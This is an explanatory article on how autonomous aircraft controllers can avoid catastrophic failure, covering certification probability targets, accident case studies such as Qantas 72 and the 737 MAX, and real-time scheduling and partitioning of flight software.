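# Safety of autonomous aircraft controllers: avoiding catastrophic failure under unanticipated events

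## What must an autonomous aircraft controller do, and how rare must catastrophic failure be?

An autonomous aircraft controller is software that chooses and carries out an aircraft's manoeuvres without a pilot's moment-to-moment commands. Researchers were building such controllers in the 1990s, and the first are now reaching civil aviation. China has certified EHang's pilotless passenger aircraft, and in March 2026 the US government selected a project in Albuquerque, with Reliable Robotics as partner, to gain early experience of autonomous operations, according to New Atlas' *FAA greenlights eVTOL aircraft operations across the USA*. By December 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had not yet certified any electric air taxi design, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

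Regulators are slow because a mistake in the air can kill everyone aboard and people on the ground. Aviation rules define a catastrophic failure as one that would cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Most engineering in this field is meant to make such failures extremely rare.

### The layers of flight control

Flight control has four layers, each operating more slowly than the one below it. The lowest layer is software that stabilises the aircraft by reading the motion sensors and moving the control surfaces many times a second, so that a gust does not roll the aircraft over. The second layer follows a path. It holds a height, a heading or a line between two points by sending bank and pitch commands to the stabilising layer. The third layer chooses the path, such as a route, a runway or a way round a storm. The top layer decides whether to continue to the destination, divert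 to another airport or land in the nearest field.

An ordinary autopilot stabilises the aircraft and follows a path. Airliners also have a flight management system, a computer that holds the route and feeds it to the autopilot. Together they can fly the aircraft from take-off through landing while the crew watches and enters course changes. In a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight*, Atkins (1999) concluded that full automation was already possible in normal conditions, but that the system could not be called safe until it could also react to every dangerous situation that the normal plan does not cover.

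So an autonomous controller adds the two upper layers, which is hardest to do for emergencies. If the weather turns bad at the destination, the aircraft should re-route to an alternate airport, and Atkins thought that one reaction would be easy to build into existing systems. A comprehensive set of reactions is harder to build, because the software that composes them searches through possible sequences of actions, and the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Designers therefore often separate a slow planning tier from a tier that executes finished plans on time, with the fast control loops below both.

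Deciding quickly matters more in flight than in most of robotics. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for help when its software encounters a problem it can't solve. An aeroplane must keep moving forward to stay up, and once it has left the ground it has no set of states that is, in Atkins' words, "indefinitely safe". It can circle in a holding pattern only while its fuel lasts, and an air taxi drains its battery as it hovers. Some decisions in flight therefore have a hard real-time deadline, which means that the system has failed if it answers late, however good the answer is.

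### The severity classes and their targets

Aviation regulators rank each failure condition by the harm it would do, then limit how often it may occur. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all thrust, and many different broken parts or mistakes may lead to it.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance for airliners, and its terms match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) sets looser limits for small aeroplanes, which vary by class. The table gives the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour for each failure condition; 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

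| Severity | Effect | Airliners, and commuter aeroplanes (Class IV) | Class III: over 6,000 lb (2,700 kg) | Class II: several piston engines or any turbine, up to 6,000 lb | Class I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
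| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and for airliners the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the catastrophic limit. The FAA is much stricter about single failures. Designers must assume that any one component will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

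The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. People often misread it as a limit for the whole aircraft, as New Atlas did. Suppose that all the aeroplanes of one type fly a total of 100 million hours before the last one retires. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.1 times over the life of the fleet, which fits the verbal definition of the class as failures that nobody anticipates will ever happen. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause ten catastrophes.

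A hundred is in fact the number behind the rule. The FAA traces the figure to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

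10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA used the same calculation for the smallest aeroplanes, single-engine models under 6,000 pounds, which had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. It again attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, but assumed only ten catastrophic failure conditions because the aircraft are simpler. This gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition, a thousand times higher than the limit for airliners. A factor of a hundred comes from the higher accident rate, and a factor of ten comes from a guess that simpler aircraft have fewer catastrophic failure conditions.

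The limit is less exact than it looks because its inputs are rough. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them does not by itself prove a design safe. It keeps them because aircraft built under them, together with the single-failure rule and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record.

Regulators have not fully agreed on how rare catastrophic failure must be for the newest aircraft. *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, compares the limits in force or in draft. EASA requires 10⁻⁹ for air taxis that fly over congested areas. ANAC proposes 10⁻⁸ for those with two to six passengers, starting from one fatal accident per 100,000 hours and assuming a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. An FAA draft also set 10⁻⁸ for flights that carry paying passengers, but in 2026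 the agency dropped the distinction between paying and private flights, and its final policy classifies these aircraft only by seats and weight, The Air Current reported. For remotely piloted aircraft, guidance from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ depending on type and weight.

Some definitions of a catastrophe don't fit an aircraft with nobody aboard. The standards body ASTM defines a catastrophe by deaths among the occupants, or the death or incapacitation of a flight crew member, but a pilotless cargo aircraft has neither occupants nor flight crew. The FAA's wording, multiple fatalities, can include people on the ground. Historically, they have been a small share of those killed. In two decades of accident data for private and small commercial flying, ANAC found about two deaths on the ground for every hundred aboard.

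Autonomy also undermines the calculations behind the limits. Those calculations attributed only a tenth of accidents to the aircraft's systems, and ANAC attributes most of the rest to piloting errors, poor judgement, operations and weather. When software replaces the pilot, the pilot's decisions become part of the systems' share, which doesn't allow for them. Replacing the pilot also removes a safeguard, because the FAA lets a manufacturer rely on the crew to notice and correct a failure if the task is reasonable, whereas an autonomous controller has to do this itself. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify how often crews get this wrong.

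A programming mistake is also hard to express as a rate per flight hour. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a software flaw is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until a particular situation triggers it. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors, not failures, and relies on the rigour of the development process (graded in design assurance levels, which a later section explains) to keep them out.

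### Three ways to cause a crash

If a small cargo aeroplane with two propeller engines and no pilot loses its left engine just after take-off, a hundred metres above the runway, the right engine keeps pulling off-centre. The nose swings left and the left wing begins to drop, while the dead propeller adds drag and the speed falls. The controller has a few seconds to apply right rudder, lower the nose to keep up speed and turn the dead propeller's blades edge-on to the airflow. It must then choose whether to climb away on one engine, return to the runway or land straight ahead.

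The controller can act too late. The rudder works only while enough air flows over it, so below a certain speed even full rudder cannot hold the nose straight. If the aeroplane slows to that speed in five seconds and the planner needs eight to work out a perfect return to the runway, the aeroplane crashes because the plan comes too late.

A controller can also act in time but do the wrong thing in a situation its designers prepared it for. For example, it may have a plan for a failed left engine, but a faulty sensor or a coding error leads it to shut down the right engine instead. Because the specification covers this emergency, testing has a fair chance of exposing the fault before anyone flies.

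The remaining possibility is an unanticipated event, one for which the controller has no prepared response. Atkins distinguishes situations that a planner leaves out because they are too improbable from situations missing from the planner's model of the world. The situations missing from the model can be divided further into those the designers forgot and those nobody could have described, because the two need different remedies.

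The chance that both engines stop depends on whether their failures are independent. If they are, and each engine fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. That is below even the airliner limit, so a designer might reasonably leave this case out. Atkins' planner, an extension of an earlier system called CIRCA, can ignore states below a chosen probability because a computer of limited speed cannot always run every safeguard in time. The thesis accepts that the aircraft may still enter one of those states. But a flock of birds or a tank of contaminated fuel can stop both engines at once, and the two failure rates cannot then simply be multiplied. The FAA therefore counts failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

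Now suppose that the left engine drops to 40 per cent of its power. The designers' model has only two states for an engine, working and failed. The test for "failed" is never met, so the engine-failure plan never starts, and the controller keeps commanding a climb that the aeroplane cannot achieve. Partial power loss is an ordinary fault that the designers left out of the model, and a careful review or an experienced mechanic could have added it.

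The hardest case is an engine failure with effects that nobody had listed. Near Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, parts flew off an airliner's engine and severed all its hydraulic lines, which the crew needed to move the control surfaces. Atkins judged that this would have been hard to consider possible in advance, because the aircraft had redundant backup systems and nobody had recorded such a case before. Arguably, it belongs with the events that designers dismiss as too unlikely, since the backups made a total loss of hydraulics seem impossible. The boundary between unimagined events and dismissed ones also shifts with experience. The FAA now points to separate rules for engines that throw out parts of their rotors.

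More computing power lets a planner cover less likely events, and better reviews catch forgotten ones, but neither helps with an event that no one can describe. To handle such an event, the controller would have to recognise that something is wrong without being able to identify it, and still respond in time. Atkins built a system to do this, but it works only if its model already contains every event that leads quickly to catastrophic failure. An unknown fault at cruising height may leave minutes to respond, but one at a hundred metres with one engine dead would break that condition, because it would lead quickly to catastrophic failure without being in the model.

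## What has happened when flight automation met events its designers had not foreseen?

Flight automation met unforeseen events long before anyone put a neural network in an aircraft. In the four cases below, engineers had set all the controllers' rules by conventional means, without any learning from data. Regulators had approved three of the four aircraft types to carry passengers. The fourth, the X-15, was a research aircraft.

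### The X-15, November 1967

The US Air Force and NASA made 199 flights with the rocket-powered X-15 between 1959 and 1968. A bomber dropped it at 45,000 feet, and it climbed to the edge of space before descending through thickening air. A small movement of a control surface turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but hardly at all in thin air. A controller with a fixed gain, which is how much control movement it applies for a given error, will therefore be sluggish in some conditions or unstable in others.

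One of the three X-15s carried a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how. The controller raised the gain until the aircraft showed signs of oscillating, then lowered it. To detect the oscillation, it filtered its own output for movement at about half a cycle per second and compared the size of the result with a fixed threshold:

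y = |G(s)·δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G(s) is the filter and k is the threshold. The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it otherwise, so it operated close to instability by design. Pilots generally rated the aircraft's handling as good as or better than that of the other two X-15s, but engineers knew that near maximum gain the MH-96 tended to fall into a limit cycle, an oscillation that the controller's own corrections keep going.

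On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft with several experiments aboard. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, and the electrical noise disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Malfunction lights came on 21 seconds after the arcing began. Adams reported them and continued the planned manoeuvres, while the nose began to drift slowly to the right. His attitude indicator had two display modes, and he probably misread one as the other. He also switched to a separate stick for the thrusters and apparently forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96.

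Just under four minutes after launch, Adams radioed that he was in a spin. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their stops as fast as they would go. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

It is debatable how much of this was the controller's fault. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model reproduced the drift, the dive and the oscillation, and the simulated aircraft survived the same fault when it had a modern adaptive controller. But they chose the 80 per cent figure themselves, and their model could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the people and the displays. They think the flight could very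 likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. They still attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from the oscillation.

The changes that followed dealt mostly with people. NASA added heading and attitude displays to the control room and screened pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The vertigo theory now looks weak, because Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

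### Qantas flight 72, October 2008

An Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down twice in smooth air at 37,000 feet, injuring 119 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traced the cause to a filter that had worked for 16 years.

The pilots of an A330 do not move the control surfaces directly. Their sticks send signals to computers, which can also push the nose down on their own to prevent a stall. For this the computers need the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three sensor units each supply a value. For most measurements the computers use the middle one of the three, so that a single bad unit cannot do harm. Airbus could not do this for angle of attack, because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways both can be wrong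 together and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged units 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

1. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit strayed for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, they accepted the next average as it came. They did not compare it with the third unit, and they did not apply the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

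Under these rules, neither a single short spike nor a permanent fault did harm, but two spikes could get through if the first lasted less than a second and the second was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. This happened over the Indian Ocean. Unit 1 gave a false 50.6 degrees while unit 2 gave a correct 2.3, and the computers acted on the average, about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded at once, one with four degrees of nose-down elevator and the other with six. A larger error that raised the average above 30 degrees would have done less damage, because the computers would have switched off one of the two functions.

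Unit 1 had begun sending false data two minutes before the first dive. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of stall warnings, overspeed warnings and fault messages, but no instruction to switch off the unit's air data, the one action that would have helped. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back at once, but for almost two seconds his stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet (210 metres) in 23 seconds, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew flew by hand to Learmonth, using the instruments that still agreed with one another, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

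The filter came from a redesign that Airbus made after a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, when the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one. The redesign introduced the flaw. The safety assessment had listed the outcome, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. But the analysts found only one way it could happen, two units failing together, and calculated the chance of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour. They also considered faults in a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle them. The supplier's analysis of the sensor unit had not identified repeated spikes as a failure mode.

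The ATSB counted one such event in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A rate based on one event is uncertain, but at that rate the A330 met the numerical target for hazardous failures even with the flaw.

Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that behaved in this way. When the same fault struck another Qantas A330 that December, the pilots switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then rewrote the filter without the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings jump repeatedly.

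### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and the engines tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up with the switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor reading was still high, pushed the nose down again.

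On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who applied less trim. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. That crew knew of the Lion Air accident and used the switches that cut electric power to the tail trim. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. When they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopian investigators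 blamed an electrical fault for the sensor's failure, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird strike more likely.

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the final report of Indonesia's investigators, the company classed this as a major failure in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and trim against it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The NTSB noted in 2019 that these tests left out the false sensor reading that would set MCAS off. A real sensor failure also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and makes the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots in the tests had a much easier problem than the pilots in the accidents. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could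 move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can no longer move the tail so far that pilots can't counter it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

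### The A320 recall, 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in clear, smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command. The dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet (30 metres), but 22 people suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa.

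According to BEA's notice, the event likely occurred during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator-and-aileron computers, either of which can take over from the other. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that one of these computers had malfunctioned and that JetBlue replaced it.

Airbus announced four weeks later that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. A fast particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, and the software then calculates with a wrong number. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the weakness was in one type of computer running software version L104, and the remedy was to replace that software with version L103+. European and American regulators required the change on the day Airbus announced it. About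 545 aircraft in the United States alone needed it, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

Solar radiation may not have been to blame. Belgium's solar research centre, SIDC, reports in *single event upset* that the sun was producing no burst of high-energy particles in late October, and that most specialists suspect a cosmic ray from elsewhere. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), does not mention radiation. It says that Airbus identified a concern with the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor, and that the investigation is continuing. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, three passengers who are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, point out that BEA attributed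 the event to a switch between computers, while Airbus attributed it to radiation. The two accounts are compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have triggered a switch to the other.

### Which of these events could the designers have listed?

Designers could probably have foreseen all four events, at least in outline. On the 737 MAX and the A330, they had even written down the dangerous outcome. Boeing misjudged how pilots would cope with that outcome, while Airbus misjudged what could cause it. Causes are harder to check, because even a short list of bad outcomes can have an enormous number of them.

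Engineers knew the X-15 could enter a limit cycle but had not considered that a motor in a wingtip experiment might start the chain of events leading to one. The general hazard in the A320 case, particle strikes, was also familiar. The ATSB considered whether a particle strike had triggered the sensor unit's fault on Qantas 72. It did not have enough evidence to decide, but it warned in 2011 that such strikes were a continuing risk to aircraft electronics and that no specific certification requirement covered them. By then, European regulators had asked Airbus to consider particle strikes on the A380 and A350, both newer types than the A320, which dates from 1988.

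Late changes to a design deserve particular suspicion. The A330's filter replaced one that had failed a flight test, and Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer after first assessing the system. A software version may also have introduced the A320's weakness, since Airbus' remedy was to install a different version. European regulators told the ATSB that they would not normally look closely at a change like the A330's new filter and would generally see only the final design.

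The ATSB thinks that analysts could probably have found the A330's flaw by checking every type of input in each of the filter's modes, and especially during transitions between modes. This is practical for a small function or a single late change, but it would be a huge task for a whole flight control system. The ATSB noted that even automated analysis tools mostly start from known equipment faults. They would probably have missed a pair of spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

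On both the A330 and the 737 MAX, the software did what its specification required, so better programming would not have helped. The ATSB found wide agreement among specialists that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually worked as specified.

### What the crews contributed

The crews' part in recovery ranged from very little to everything. On the JetBlue flight the autopilot levelled the aircraft by itself, and the pilots' main decision was to land early. On Qantas 72 the computers blocked the captain's inputs during the worst two seconds, and the false command then ended on its own. His pull on the stick limited the height loss. More unusually, in a situation no procedure covered, he stopped trusting his own display because it disagreed with the first officer's and with the standby instruments. He also left the autopilot off so that he could react faster to another dive.

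The night before the Lion Air accident, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut power to the tail trim, flew on by hand and landed safely at Jakarta. The fault was therefore survivable, but only if the pilots recognised it amid several misleading warnings. A design that relies on pilots to do this has an unreliable safeguard. The X-15's pilot, Adams, helped the aircraft recover from a spin at about five times the speed of sound, but he had earlier left engaged the controller that finally destroyed it.

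With nobody aboard, an autonomous controller would need a substitute for the Qantas captain's scepticism. It would also need a way to disable one of its own functions when that function is causing the trouble, as pilots can with the trim cut-out switches on the 737.

### The cases nobody investigates

Investigators mostly study flights on which someone was hurt or something broke, so their reports underrepresent faults that the automation handled safely. The sensor unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew had false stall warnings for half an hour, but the filter rejected all the bad data and the aircraft flew normally. Mechanics reset and tested the unit, found nothing wrong and left it in service. The ATSB thought this reasonable, since equipment faults are common on modern aircraft and airlines cannot investigate every one.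 Even on the accident flight, the filter stopped almost all of the spikes in the data.

Few records exist of successes like these. The ATSB found that manufacturers often do not hear of a fault unless the airline removes the unit and returns it, and that nobody had systematically measured how much software design flaws contribute to flight control incidents. Airbus pointed out to the investigators that its more computerised airliners have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, though newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways. Four accident histories are good evidence of how automation fails, but they cannot show how often it fails or how many crashes it has prevented.

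## How can a controller be guaranteed to act in time?

Investigators have not blamed any of those four upsets on a late computer response. Flight control computers run small programs on a fixed timetable, and engineers have had a mathematical theory for checking such timetables since 1973. An autonomous controller adds traffic monitoring, route planning and sometimes neural networks, and some of that software has an unpredictable running time.

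### Checking a timetable

*Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) set out the scheduling theory for computers that control physical equipment, such as an antenna tracking a spacecraft. Each task has a worst-case execution time C, the longest it can take to finish on the given hardware if it is not interrupted, and a period T, the time between one request for the task and the next. Each run must finish before the next request, so the period also sets the deadline. A scheduler chooses which task runs at each moment and can interrupt one task to start another.

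Suppose that a small controller runs three tasks on one processor, with times in milliseconds:

| Task | C | T | C/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Traffic monitoring | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Path replanning | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |

The utilisation is the sum of the last column:

U = Σ C/T = 0.90

These tasks can keep the processor busy 90 per cent of the time, a utilization (U) of 0.9. If U were above 1, no scheduler could meet every deadline. When U is below 1, whether every deadline is met depends on how the scheduler chooses which task to run.

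The simplest schedulers give each task a fixed priority. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed order works, then so does the order that puts the shortest period first. They also proved that with this order n tasks always meet their deadlines if

U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

This limit is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows.

The limit is below 1 because the timing of requests can make a task miss its deadline even when the processor has spare capacity. For example, attitude control might share the processor with one other task, which needs 6 ms in every 14. If both fall due together, attitude control runs for the first 4 ms and the other task runs for the next 6. Attitude control starts again at 10 ms and holds the processor until 14 ms, when the other task's deadline arrives. The other task finished at 10 ms, but it would have missed its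 deadline if it had needed any longer, even though U is only 0.83.

An earliest-deadline-first scheduler always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. At 10 ms it would let the other task continue, because that task's deadline is at 14 ms and attitude control's is at 20 ms. Liu and Layland proved that this rule meets every deadline if and only if U ≤ 1, so the other task could now take up to 8.4 ms. The rule works badly when a task overruns. If a planner gets stuck in a loop and misses its deadline, that deadline remains the earliest, so attitude control never runs again unless some other mechanism stops the planner. Under fixed priorities, attitude control would keep interrupting the planner every 10 ms, which may be worth the lost capacity on an aircraft.

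The three tasks in the table exceed the limit of 0.78, but they may still meet their deadlines, because the limit allows for the worst possible combination of periods. An exact test uses another of Liu and Layland's results, that a task waits longest when every task of higher priority falls due at the same moment. The longest response time R, from a task's request to its completion, then satisfies

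R_i = C_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ C_j

The sum runs over every task j with a higher priority than task i. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, so ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ counts how many times task j falls due while task i is unfinished. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and recalculate until R stops changing. For replanning, R starts at 30 ms, rises to 52, 74 and 82, and settles at 86. In those 86 ms, attitude control runs nine times (36 ms), traffic monitoring runs twice (20 ms) and replanning runs for 30 ms. The same method gives 4 ms for attitude control and 18 ms for traffic monitoring, so every task meets its deadline.

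If replanning needs 42 ms, it misses its deadline, because attitude control takes 40 ms of every 100 and traffic monitoring takes 20, leaving only 40. Processor utilization U is then 1.02, so an earliest-deadline-first scheduler would fail too. Replanning could take as much as 40 ms, with U exactly 1, only because each period in this example is a multiple of the shorter ones. Liu and Layland pointed out that fixed priorities can use the full processor when periods are related this way.

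### Reaction takes longer than response

Response time is measured from when a task falls due, which may be well after the danger appears. The traffic monitoring task reads its sensors every 50 ms. If another aircraft comes into range just after a reading, the task cannot detect it until the next run, almost 50 ms later, and that run may take 18 ms to finish. The reaction time can therefore approach the task's period plus its response time, T + R, or 68 ms.

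These delays accumulate when tasks pass results to one another. Replanning may have just started work on old traffic data, which can add as much as 186 ms, and attitude control can then add another 14 ms. The control surfaces may not move until 268 ms after the other aircraft appeared, although the three response times total only 108 ms. At 60 metres per second, the aircraft flies 16 metres in those 268 ms.

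Checking more often shortens the wait but uses more processor time. Halving the period of traffic monitoring to 25 ms would raise U from 0.90 to 1.10. Designers therefore need to know how quickly each danger can develop. CIRCA, the planner in the next section, uses this information to set the intervals in its cyclic schedules. The same delay also applies to any monitor meant to override a faulty controller.

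In their 1973 model, Liu and Layland assumed that every task with a hard deadline recurs at regular intervals, which emergencies do not. They treated failure recovery as a special routine that displaces the regular tasks and has no hard deadline of its own, but just after an aircraft loses an engine, recovery may have the most important deadline. A designer can reserve time for recovery in every cycle, as if the emergency recurred at the shortest possible interval, but Liu and Layland warned that such assumptions could severely limit how much of the processor is usable. They described regular requests and constant running times as "the most important and least defensible" of their assumptions.

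### How long can a task take?

All these calculations depend on C, so if a designer's value for C is too low, the proof that every task meets its deadline is invalid. Timing a program over many runs gives only the longest time observed. Static analysis tools instead use a model of the processor to examine every path through the program and find a limit that no run can exceed. They must assume the worst case where information is missing, so this limit is usually higher than any measured time.

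Modern processors make this analysis harder. They keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the same instruction can be quick or slow depending on what ran before it. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* attributes the difficulty to this dependence on history, which comes from features that make processors faster on average.

Some published "worst-case" times are not upper bounds. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) describes a neural network that detects faults in aerospace power systems. It reports an average time of 6.90 ms on a programmable chip and a worst case of 14.40 ms. The experimenters measured the total time for 1,000 samples of each fault type and divided by 1,000, so the worst case is the average for the slowest type. A single sample that took 100 ms would raise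 its type's average by less than 0.1 ms.

### Tasks that delay one another

The response-time equation also assumes that tasks are independent, but real tasks share data. Suppose attitude control and replanning both use a record of the aircraft's position, and each locks the record while using it so the other cannot read it half-written. Replanning takes the lock at 49.5 ms and needs it for 1 ms. At 50 ms attitude control starts and has to wait for the lock. Traffic monitoring, which does not use the record, is due at the same moment. Its priority is lower than attitude control's but higher than replanning's, so it runs for the next 10 ms while replanning still holds the lock, and attitude control misses its deadline at 60 ms.

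Engineers call this priority inversion. The usual remedy is to raise replanning to attitude control's priority while it holds a lock that attitude control needs. Attitude control then waits 0.5 ms in this case and never more than 1 ms, so its longest response time rises from 4 to 5 ms.

A task may also have to wait for a lock that another core holds, if the processor has several cores running programs in parallel. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, describes a lock that serves cores in order of arrival. With n cores, each holding the lock for at most C_cs, the longest wait is

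B = (n − 1) × C_cs

which comes to 3 ms for four cores and a 1 ms lock. Ruiz, who works for the software company AdaCore, also recommends assigning each task permanently to one core, so that engineers can analyse each core much as they would a single processor.

Programs on different cores can slow one another even if they share no data, because they compete for the same memory, caches and internal connections. Avionics makers cannot easily avoid this by using single-core processors, which are becoming scarce. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) warns that such competition can make a program take much longer than it does alone. If competition lengthened attitude control from 4 to 6 ms in the example above, U would rise to 1.10 and replanning would miss its deadline.

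EASA calls each route for this kind of delay an interference channel. For the most critical software, the manufacturer must identify the channels that could affect its programs, verify its remedy for each one, and show that all the programs finish in time when they run together. EASA wants tests on the actual processor, because a simulation may not reproduce the chip maker's proprietary internal mechanisms. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (January 2024) gives equivalent guidance for the United States.

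A list of interference channels can be incomplete, as the A330 analysts' list of causes was. According to Ruiz, many channels originate deep in the hardware, where software cannot control them and engineers struggle to model them. EASA suggests that manufacturers consider a safety net outside the processor to detect and contain failures within it.

### Keeping programs apart

Partitioning limits the harm one program can do to another, even when nobody foresaw the cause. Under ARINC 653, an industry standard for avionics operating systems, each partition has its own memory, which other partitions cannot overwrite, and runs in its own fixed time slots on a repeating schedule.

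The three example tasks would fit into a timetable that repeats every 10 ms, with 4 ms for attitude control, 2 for traffic monitoring, 3 for replanning and 1 to spare. Traffic monitoring would need five windows to complete its 10 ms of work, and replanning would need ten. If we ignore the time spent switching between partitions, the longest response times are 4, 46 and 99 ms, compared with 4, 18 and 86 under fixed priorities. The tasks still meet their deadlines, though traffic monitoring takes more than twice as long. But if a fault made traffic monitoring run without end, it would use up only its own windows, whereas under fixed priorities it would prevent replanning from ever running.

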